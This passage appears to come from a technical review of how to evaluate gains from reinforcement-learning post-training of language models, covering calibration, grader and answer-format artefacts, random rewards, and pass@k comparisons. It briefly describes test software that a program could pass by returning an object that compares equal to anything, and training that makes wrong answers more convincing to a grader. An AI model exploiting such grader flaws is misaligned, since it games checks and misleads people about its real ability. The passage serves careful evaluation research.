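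More often, post-training has made calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a possible theoretical explanation. It predicts that learning to predict text, in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, can calibrate a model's confidence in the meanings of its answers. The theory doesn't predict this calibration after reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization, but it doesn't rule it out.

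The reward used in training also affects calibration. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning with this kind of reward hurt calibration. Adding a reward for accurate confidence improved calibration, and accuracy stayed high.

The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can shrink without calibration improving in a useful sense. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. The gap halves, but the stated confidence still doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained with GRPO. Evaluators should therefore also check whether the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

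### Scoring refusals separately

Calibration affects the per-query counts when a model starts to say "I don't know". Most benchmarks give a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer, so a query that the model could still solve may count as lost. The remedy is to run the benchmark twice, once with the normal prompt and once with an instruction to give a best guess. In this made-up example, the model answers each of 100 queries once:

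| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, must answer | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Trained model, normal prompt | 44 | 26 | 30 |
| Trained model, must answer | 51 | 49 | 0 |

The trained model seems to have lost six points with the normal prompt, but there is no such loss when it is forced to answer. Of the 30 queries it had declined, it got 7 right and 23 wrong when forced, so most of its refusals were sensible.

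The model's 63% accuracy on the 70 queries it chose to answer would overstate its ability, because it leaves out queries the model would mostly have got wrong. To count newly solved and lost queries, the evaluator should require both models to answer every query, using the same instruction and several samples per query. If the trained model still refuses, the evaluator can write the start of an answer for it to continue. A wrong answer at that point is better evidence of lost ability than a refusal, although training to refuse may also have made the forced answers worse.

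### Is a more reliable model a more able one?

Suppose training raises a model's chance of answering a query correctly from 2% to 90%. Before training, a user needed 50 attempts on average and a way to recognise the correct answer. Now one attempt is usually enough. For users, this is a valuable improvement in ability, even if it is called sharpening.

Yue and colleagues instead study the limits of what a model can solve, and state that they are not measuring practical usefulness. Pass@256 for this query was already 99.4% before training, so by their measure almost nothing changed. The rise to 90% is the relevant result for a user choosing a model. Testing whether training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model requires queries that the base model had almost no chance of solving.

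The rise to 90% is also more than strict sharpening can usually achieve. Raising the probabilities of final answers to a power can take the correct answer from 2% to 90% only if every wrong answer started below 2%. If even one wrong answer started at 3%, it would stay ahead of the correct answer, which could then never reach 50%. In that case, training must have changed the order of the answers.

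## Gains that come from the grader, the answer format or the prompt

In practice, a correct sample is one that the grader accepts. Suppose a model reaches the right answer with probability a, the grader accepts a share s of its right answers, and it also accepts a share f of its wrong ones. The success probability that the evaluator measures is then

p = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Training can raise p without changing a. If a is 0.5 and f is zero, learning to put the answer where the grader reads it might raise a model's s from 0.6 to 0.95, which would raise its accuracy from 30% to 47.5%. A resampling control can't detect this, because p really has changed.

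### Unread answers and unsuitable prompts

Graders for maths questions usually extract one final answer and compare it with a reference. Many look for the answer inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command, so a model that writes "the total is 7" without the box gets no credit. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a fallback in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. When the reference answer is a letter from A to E and the first extraction step doesn't return such a letter, the code searches the text for one, so the same response can pass with the fallback and fail without it.

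A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer also counts as wrong. Some models reach the limit because they repeat themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found repetition in up to about 40% of responses to MATH-500 from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 20% from the 7B version, compared with about 2% from a small Llama model. Training that teaches a model to stop and answer is useful, but it may not help the model solve anything new. Evaluators can check this by reporting the share of responses that hit the limit before and after training, and by raising the limit.

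The prompt can hold a model back in similar ways. The same paper put one worked example in the prompt of the untrained 7B model, and its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. A trained model has often practised with the exact prompt that the evaluator uses, while the base model has not. Du and colleagues, who closed nearly all of the gap on GSM8K by giving the base model worked examples, also tried examples with the trained model:

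| Benchmark and prompt | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no examples | 39.6% | 76.0% |
| GSM8K, with examples | 74.8% | 73.2% |
| MATH-500, no examples | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| MATH-500, with examples | 45.2% | 45.0% |

On MATH-500, training seems to add 25 points when the prompt has no examples and nothing when it includes them, partly because the examples lowered the trained model's score. As with temperature, the comparison is fairer when each model gets its best prompt, chosen on separate queries. When each model gets the better of these two prompts, training adds 1.2 points on GSM8K and 16.2 on MATH-500.

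### How much of the gain is format learning?

Du and colleagues also graded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in two ways. Strict grading, like the training reward, required the correct answer to be inside a box or answer tag. Lenient grading accepted the correct answer without either.

| | Strict | Lenient | Used a box or tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

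Strict accuracy more than tripled, while the change in lenient accuracy was within the noise. To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into often interpretable features. About 86% of the total increase in feature activity came in the first 50 of 600 training steps. Most of it was in formatting features, such as those for paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas, and features linked to reasoning changed later. The 86% measures feature activity, not the share of the score gain that came from formatting. But when the researchers boosted the same features in the base model, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2% without any training.

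Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy reached 40.8% under both strict and lenient grading. The base model's lenient accuracy in that evaluation was 30.0%, so roughly 30% of the strict gain remained under lenient grading. This estimate is rough because, judging by the percentages, the test appears to have had only 120 queries.

Answer format can also matter for larger models. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter multilingual model, and its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose by 34.8 points. The share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers barely changed, from 91.1% to 92.6%. By their calculation, 95% of the gain was associated with the increase in boxing.

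They point out that this doesn't prove the unboxed answers were right, because the model may have left out the box when it was stuck. They did not regrade those answers. However, before training, the model scored only about 50% on MATH but 72.9% on AIME 2025, a much harder competition. Training raised the AIME score by only 1.5 points. The model could probably already solve far more of MATH before training than the 50% it scored.

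A more forgiving rule for extracting answers removes some of the gain that comes from answer format. In their paper on diversity collapse, Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the reference. This raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, and they conclude that short reinforcement learning runs partly teach a model to present its answers in the format the grader requires. Under the same rule, GRPO still raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 77.5%, so that part of the gain did not come from where the model put its box. However, the rule also gives a response that boxes several guesses several chances to be marked correct.

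*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) instead attributes the gains to better reasoning. It sorted every wrong MATH-500 response into format errors and reasoning errors, and found few format errors in any of its models. But it counted repetitive and unfinished responses as reasoning errors, while the paper on training with one example suggests that less repetition may account for much of what it calls "format fixing". So part of the disagreement is about how to classify a response that never reaches an answer. The one-example paper did also find some improvement that rewarding format or adding an example to the prompt could not easily reproduce.

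### Small grader errors and many samples

Accepting wrong answers is a bigger problem when the evaluator draws many samples. If each wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, the pass@k formula gives the chance that the grader accepts at least one of k wrong answers:

| Wrong answers accepted | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 47% | 92% |
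| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% | 100% |

If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, a model that never solves a query would seem to solve it 47% of the time at k = 64. If the errors all come from 1% of queries with wrong reference answers, the effect may stay near 1% however many samples the evaluator draws. A resampling control includes the base model's false accepts, but it can't correct for training that makes wrong answers more convincing to the grader.

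Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, describes an extreme case. Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both trained with GRPO, produced code that Python could not parse in 63% and 67% of their answers to 421 programming queries. Nearly all the errors in the worse model were mismatched closing brackets. A 72-billion-parameter judge, which read the code without running it, still accepted 61% of that model's unparseable answers. The table shows how far the model was behind the base model:

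| | k = 1 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 16.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Running the tests | 22.3 points | 15.9 points |

The judge's scores hardly distinguish the base model, with a pass@128 of 97.2%, from the damaged model, which usually writes invalid code but scores 96.4%. Rejecting code that doesn't parse lowered the damaged model's score to 66.5% and left the base model's unchanged. This check takes little compute, but code that parses can still be wrong.

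### Five graders, one set of answers

In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat tested how much the choice of grader affects the measured gain. Fetanat trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different rewards, saved 32 answers per query from each version, and scored the same answers with several graders. The maths graders were an exact text match, a numerical comparison, a check for algebraic equality, and two language-model judges. Under all five, the gains in pass@32 were 28 to 33 points, and for any one trained model the measured gain differed by at most 1.1 points between graders.

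This agreement makes grader error an unlikely explanation for the gain, but the base model's scores look too low. Its pass@32 was 61% to 65%, depending on the grader, on a test combining MATH-500 with 1,319 easier GSM8K queries. Talwar and colleagues reported 77.0% for the same model on MATH-500 alone, with one selected answer per query. An untrained Llama model of similar size also scored 95.2% on maths under the strong judge. A prompt or length limit that didn't suit the base model could explain its low scores, and all five graders would still agree because they graded the same saved answers.

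On code, the problem was a lack of headroom. The base model's pass@32 was above 95% under both judges, so training could add less than five points. The measured gains were 0.24 to 1.43 points, or one to six of the 421 queries. For two training runs that differed only in their random seed, the gains were 0.48 and 1.43 points under the weaker judge, and 0.71 for both runs under the stronger one. Fetanat had not saved the judges' verdicts for each query, so paired intervals could not be calculated. The study leaves open whether training improved the model's coding.

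The test software was faulty, so running the tests did not settle the matter. For HumanEval, the software defined the function containing the tests but never called it. For another benchmark, APPS, it stored the tests as text and never ran them. Some scripts also counted a program as correct if it passed more than half of its tests, and a program could pass by returning an object that compared as equal to anything. These faults could turn a failure into a pass, but never the reverse. Fetanat excluded three models whose training rewards had come from this software and withheld the test results for the other trained models.

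Tests can also reject code that solves the task. Each task in the MBPP benchmark comes with tests that call a function by a particular name, but the prompts in this study did not give the name. About 94% of the untrained Qwen model's failed answers ended in an error because the expected name did not exist. When Fetanat added the name to the prompt and sampled new answers, the model's pass@128 rose from 0.125 to 0.794, and an untrained Llama model's rose from 0.167 to 0.817.

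A model that learned during training to guess the expected names could therefore appear to solve most of the benchmark for the first time. Fetanat originally took a gap of more than 50 points between the judge and the tests as a sign that the judge was too generous, but later withdrew that interpretation. The gap was only 5 to 9 points on HumanEval, where the prompt gives the name.

### Gains from random rewards

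Training can raise scores even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after GRPO training with random rewards, and 29.1 points after training with correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so if it is 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. They argue that random updates therefore still favour what the model was already likely to write. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote its solutions in the style of Python code, without running any, and these solutions were correct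 more often than its others. Training with random rewards made this style more common.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead points to contamination, meaning the model had seen the benchmark in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

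Neither explanation covers all the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well, and calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything directly. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two tasks where it almost never wrote code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorisation inside the network, but it treats every question whose answer went from wrong to right as leaked, when some of these changes could be format fixes or chance.

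Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the training algorithm. Accuracy stayed flat with simpler algorithms but could rise or fall considerably with GRPO and the related method PPO. In a simple choice problem with no language model, a policy trained with GRPO drifted towards the options it was more likely to choose at the start.

Low baselines make all these gains harder to interpret. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, understated their base models' scores. They also argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat its base model given a few worked examples in the prompt. Published MATH-500 scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B include 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 64.5% with the any-box rule and 75.4% with one worked example. The settings differ in other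 ways, but the scores span a wider range than the gain from training with random rewards.

*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, describes the cause as unresolved. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, from the same month, applied random rewards to successive checkpoints of OLMo models. Early checkpoints barely improved under either random or correct rewards. Later checkpoints improved under correct rewards, and some from mid-training also reached high accuracy under random rewards. This suggests that the effect depends on what the model has already learned. A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control for training, much as a second batch of samples is for evaluation. In the original experiment, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random rewards.

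### Requiring valid reasoning

A response can also reach the right answer by luck or through faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a sample only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the model's written reasoning) are correct.

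By ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, as k grew, and sometimes overtook it. When correct answers counted only if the reasoning was also valid, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and it had none on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

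Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why rewarding only the answer could improve the reasoning. If valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, it earns a higher reward on average, so training makes it more common. But flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer still earns the full reward. In their training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

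The main objection is that the judge can make mistakes. Checking so many solutions by hand was impractical, so the researchers used a model with 8 billion parameters, which they call "not infallible". It checked each solution several times, and they reported results for three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the checks to approve. The trained model scored well even under the strictest rule. Repeated checks help with random errors, but not with a kind of mistake that the judge consistently misses. False accepts also accumulate as k grows, as they do when grading answers.

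The judge could also favour the trained model's style. It assessed whether the reasoning was complete as well as accurate, so it might reject a terse but sound solution from the base model. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand, including some on the hardest problems, and found many cases where the base model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. To measure the gap between the models reliably, they would also need the judge's error rates on each model's solutions, estimated from a random sample that people had marked without knowing which model wrote each solution.

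### Scores from different evaluation runs

A comparison also depends on running the same evaluation before and after training. Raj and colleagues scored their models in sessions weeks apart and could not recover the evaluation software versions or the query identifiers. According to one table caption, the scores for the starting model and the trained model came from a single session, which contradicts the rest of the paper.

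The researchers know of one change to the evaluation software. In late August 2026, the exact-match rule for some question-answering benchmarks began to accept the reference text inside a longer answer. The starting model's session used this permissive rule, and the trained model's session used the strict one. For their main comparison, the researchers rescored the affected benchmarks with the strict rule. Elsewhere they used a measure of word overlap that the change did not affect. If the software changed in other ways between sessions, nobody can separate those effects from the effects of training. The results also lack query identifiers, so readers can't match them query by query. They therefore can't count the queries that the trained model newly solved or newly failed, or calculate a paired interval.

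An earlier version of the comparison used the wrong starting model, a checkpoint from the previous pass through the training data. With that baseline, training seemed to raise the AIME 2025 score by 40 points, when the real increase was 1.5. It also seemed to lower the MMLU score by 0.8 points, when the score had really risen by 9.5. Checking that nearly all the baseline scores matched did not reveal the mistake. The researchers found it through the recorded path to the model file.

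Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by running both models in one session, or by saving every answer and grading both sets again with the same software. Regrading can't correct for different prompts or decoding settings, so evaluators should save those too, along with checksums that identify the model files. Fetanat lacked some of these records for the models that wrote unparseable code. Less than 1% of those models' answers had failed to parse in the original study, and the cause of the change is still unknown.

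## Whether reinforcement learning makes new queries solvable

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns only from its own samples, which gives some reason to doubt that it can learn to solve anything it couldn't already solve. The sceptical argument goes like this:

- At large k, base models match or beat their RL-trained versions on pass@k.
- Pass@k at large k shows what a model can solve.
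- Therefore, reinforcement learning adds no new ability.

The conclusion also assumes that no new queries became solvable if the total number of solvable queries stayed level or fell. That may be wrong, because a model can solve some new queries while losing others. It also assumes that the training runs studied so far are representative, but a different way of training might succeed where they failed.

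### Base models at large k

The argument comes mainly from a study that Yue and colleagues released in April 2025. For maths, they compared four models (Qwen2.5 base models at 7B, 14B and 32B, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that another project had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They used six benchmarks, with 128 samples per query on most of them and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23. They also compared models trained for coding and for maths questions with pictures.

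In all three areas, the trained models were ahead at k = 1 and the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, initially led by up to nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 but also fell behind. The base models' prompts had no worked examples, which probably lowered their scores, so the prompts can't explain their lead at large k.

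Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest maths queries it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such queries, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed queries that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 queries (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model for 4 of 6.

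Their standard for a sound solution may have been lenient. One of the two AIME solutions that the paper presents as correct reasoning by the base model contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. This supports the objection by Wen and colleagues that pass@k can credit a base model with queries it solved through faulty reasoning.

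Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition queries from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

By step 450, the number of Omni-MATH queries the model could solve in 256 attempts had fallen by about 43, out of 821. Chance could plausibly produce a drop that large only if more than half of the queries had switched between solved and unsolved, so this run did reduce what the model could solve. In the early results, however, all six models, each trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, had a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH-500 than the base model, by one to six queries.

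### The same results query by query

For two of its comparisons, the paper lists which queries each model solved. Counting the changes gives:

| | Solved before | Solved after | Lost | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 30 queries | 23 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench, a slice of about 50 queries | 23 | 20 | 4 | 1 |

Yue and colleagues describe the AIME queries solved after training as nearly a subset of those solved before. These counts are weak evidence on their own. McNemar's test gives p = 0.13 for four losses and no gains, and p = 0.38 for four losses and one gain. The AIME result is also weak evidence that training can't make new queries solvable, because the base model had failed only seven queries. If training had given the model a 35% chance of solving each of them, it would still have solved none about 5% of the time. Without a second batch from the base model, we can't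 tell how many of the four losses were queries that the base model had solved by luck.

The researchers also calculated the base model's perplexity on individual solutions by the trained model. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token. The base model gave the trained model's solutions about as much probability as the more probable of its own. This fits the view that training favours solutions the base model would already write. But the test used only two AIME queries, with 16 solutions from each model, so it provides little evidence about queries that the base model never solves.

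### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested, while a version trained with reinforcement learning lost its lead over the base model as k grew. They conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns from the teacher that the base model lacks.

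We would expect this if reinforcement learning requires the model to first sample a correct answer, because a teacher can supply one that the student would almost never write. Xu and colleagues found the same contrast with a resampling control. Distillation produced more gains than self-training on AIME queries that the base model had rarely or never solved.

However, DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. The distillation result shows that the 7B model lacked some of R1's abilities, but it does not show whether R1 gained them through reinforcement learning or already had them from pretraining.

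The two 7B models also learned from different data. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one maths dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 samples per query, the fine-tuned model solved at least as many queries as the base model on all six benchmarks. The DAPO model solved fewer than the base model on four benchmarks and more on the other two, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. On Minerva, DAPO was ahead at k = 1 (40.8% to 36.0%) and well behind at k = 256 (55.2% to 66.9%).

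### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that the sceptics had studied runs that were too short, and that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. They started from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and added several measures to GRPO to keep the model exploring, including a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model and regular replacement of that copy.

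Wu and colleagues tested two versions of the ProRL model in *The Invisible Leash*, along with larger models from other developers. They drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per query, depending on the benchmark. The p-values below are from McNemar's test:

| Trained model | Newly solved | Lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 36 | 163 | below 0.001 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | below 0.001 |
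| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 0.003 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | below 0.001 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 0.01 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 0.34 |

Every model lost more queries than it gained, although the difference for the Phi-4 model could be due to chance. So the total fell at large k for ProRL too.

Version 2 of ProRL solved 5.7% of the queries its base model had failed. When Xu et al. and Labiad et al. resampled unchanged models, those models solved nearly a fifth of the queries they had previously failed. These two studies used different queries and sample counts from ProRL's, but the comparison shows that chance could account for all 48 of ProRL's gains.

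Two other results suggest that some gains are real. On three kinds of puzzle from a collection called Reasoning Gym, including one about colouring graphs, version 1 still outperformed its base model at the largest number of samples shown. Wu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. ProRL assigned these solutions a higher probability than the base model did on olympiad queries that only ProRL had solved, and a lower probability on those that only the base model had solved. Lucky samples wouldn't produce this pattern. But the evidence for gains comes from only a few queries, since version 1 newly solved five maths queries in all and version 2 nine.

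The losses may also matter less than the counts suggest. On a hard version of the graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the queries with one attempt and its base model solved 12%, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3% of the queries in 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three queries. With that many attempts, random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer, so a base model that spreads its wrong answers more widely could gain a few queries by luck. It is therefore doubtful that pass@k shows what a model can solve when k is that large.

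### Training on queries the model fails

GRPO gets no learning signal from a query if every sample is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this rules out the queries that most need new reasoning. The paper proposes a curriculum to fix this, and tests whether previously unsolved queries become solvable with the same number of samples. An unchanged model can pass that test, as the resampling results showed.

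Chen and colleagues argue that the fall in pass@256 comes from training too much on queries the model can already solve. In their run, the share of training queries that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Pass@256 is saturated on these queries, but further training on them still concentrates the model's probability on fewer solutions.

To test whether reinforcement learning makes new queries solvable, researchers trained separate models, each only on queries with the same number of correct answers in eight samples (zero, one, four or eight). The model trained on queries with no correct answers had a higher pass@256 than the base model on the harder benchmarks. Training on queries with more correct answers tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops as the number of correct answers rose.

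The model could learn from eight wrong answers to a query because these runs gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, without GRPO's comparison within each group of samples. The update made the sampled mistakes less likely and moved probability to other answers, which can include a correct one if the model already gives it some probability. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a query, so many of these queries were probably solvable at k = 256. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make rare successes more common, but not that the model solved anything it had no chance of solving before.

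Chen and colleagues then built a training method on this idea. It gives most weight to queries with no correct answers and ignores those the model usually solves. The table gives pass@256 on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Queries | Base model | New method | Difference in queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 96.2% | 96.6% | 2 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 78.5% | 78.5% | 0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 80.9% | 81.1% | less than 1 |
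| AIME 2025 | 30 | 53.3% | 63.3% | 3 |

A net gain of five or six queries out of 1,477 could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that the losses were avoidable. REINFORCE, a simpler standard algorithm, lowered pass@256 on OlympiadBench by 9.8 points, or about 66 queries. The new method avoided that drop and raised pass@1 by 8.6 points. All these results come from one training run per method on a 7B model.

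The drop in the total during the standard run doesn't rule out gains either, although most of the 38 newly solved queries counted earlier could be due to chance.

### A task family that went from 0% to 100%

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looked for a new ability across a family of similar tasks. The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a coloured tape. The factory can read and remove colours at the front, add colours at the end, and send the robot along different routes. The researchers invented a programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions in pretraining.

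In the HAS family, the model must write a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A program generated 742 training queries and 100 test queries. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the test queries with 128 samples per query.

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, because no sample ever passed. The researchers therefore trained in two stages:

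1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. This gave the model partial credit, and it began to write an occasional fully correct factory, though in fewer than 1% of samples.
2. They then rewarded only factories that passed every test case. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%. It then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The trained model solved all 100 test queries. The researchers call the sudden rise in performance grokking, a term for when a model abruptly learns to generalise after a long period without visible progress.

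Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 queries. This is much stronger evidence of a low success rate than 128 failures on a single query, which are compatible with a success probability of up to 2.3%. The 12,800 failures together put the 95% upper bound on the average success probability at 0.023%. At that rate, another 128 samples per query from the unchanged model would solve at most about three of the 100 queries on average. The trained model solved all 100, so this result hardly needs a resampling control.

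The calculation would be wrong if the researchers had picked the 100 queries because the model failed them. They took whole families from the generator instead, but they chose to study HAS because the model scored zero on it. If we allow for a choice among all 14 Manufactoria families, the bound rises to about 0.044%, and the unchanged model might solve five or six queries, still far fewer than 100.

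The result has other limits. All the queries need much the same method, so solving 100 new ones amounts to learning one new skill. The base model's scores of zero also apply to a particular prompt, which explained the language and included a short example. A prompt with a worked HAS solution might have helped the base model. Finally, the partial-credit reward gave the model information that standard RLVR does not provide, so the result does not settle whether standard RLVR can make new queries solvable.

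The recipe failed on a harder Manufactoria family, where partial credit never led to a full solution. In another experiment, the researchers replaced partial credit with practice on other families. Practice on a pattern-matching family led to success on HAS, but practice on a number-comparison family did not, although the two practice families were about equally difficult.

Sun and colleagues also trained the 4B model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, using six separate kinds of scene, such as a rotating container or a moving one. After training, the model solved 60% to 70% of queries that combined two kinds, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the queries that needed a different approach, such as those involving perfectly repeating motion.

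### Agents that search for information

A model may discover something new more easily when it can use tools and respond to the results than when it writes a single solution. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. They measured pass@(k, T), where k is the number of separate attempts and T is the number of rounds allowed in each attempt. In a round, the agent sends a search and reads the result. The sampling temperature was 0.7 throughout.

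The test had 100 queries in each of three categories. Comparison questions ask about two things that the question names, so the agent can look up each one separately. Bridge questions need two searches in order. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, the agent must first find out who the director is. The maths queries allowed no searching, and the training included no maths. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds in each, the results were:

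| Category | Base model | After GRPO | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 243 | 251 | 13 | 5 |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do on tasks that need several dependent steps. On bridge questions, the base model scored slightly higher at k = 1 (36.3% versus 33.5%), but the trained model overtook it at around k = 4. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern.

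The counts are small. Across all 300 queries, there were 13 gains and 5 losses (McNemar's test, p = 0.10). Without the maths queries, which the researchers had included as a check, expecting no effect, there were 10 gains and 2 losses (p = 0.04). The difference of four bridge questions also depends on when training stopped. After 850 of the 1,000 steps, the trained model solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the base model.

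The researchers also sampled both models at other values of T. These are the numbers of bridge questions solved in 64 attempts:

| Rounds allowed (T) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 67 | 76 | 76 | 77 |
| After GRPO | 9 | 71 | 80 | 78 | 81 |

The trained model is ahead in every column, and each column uses new samples from both models, so the lead is less likely to come from one lucky batch. However, all the columns use the same 100 questions and the same trained model.

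The results on comparison questions are less convincing. With no searches allowed, the base model solved only 6 of the 100 questions in 64 attempts at each. Such questions usually have only two plausible answers, so guessing would have solved nearly all of them, and the base model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its single-attempt accuracy also fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five. With one round, it solved 84 of the questions in 64 attempts, just two fewer than the trained model's best result. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning when to stop searching and answer.

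Zhai and colleagues define a gain in capability as solving a query that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Failing 64 times doesn't prove that the base model could never solve a query, and the researchers had no second batch from it at the same T to show how many queries it would newly solve by chance. The maths results partly substitute for that batch because training should not have affected them. The trained model solved 3 of the 16 maths queries that the base model had failed (19%), compared with 5 of 23 bridge questions (22%). By that comparison, the gains on bridge questions are about what chance would produce. The clearer difference is that the trained model lost fewer of the bridge questions that the base model had solved.

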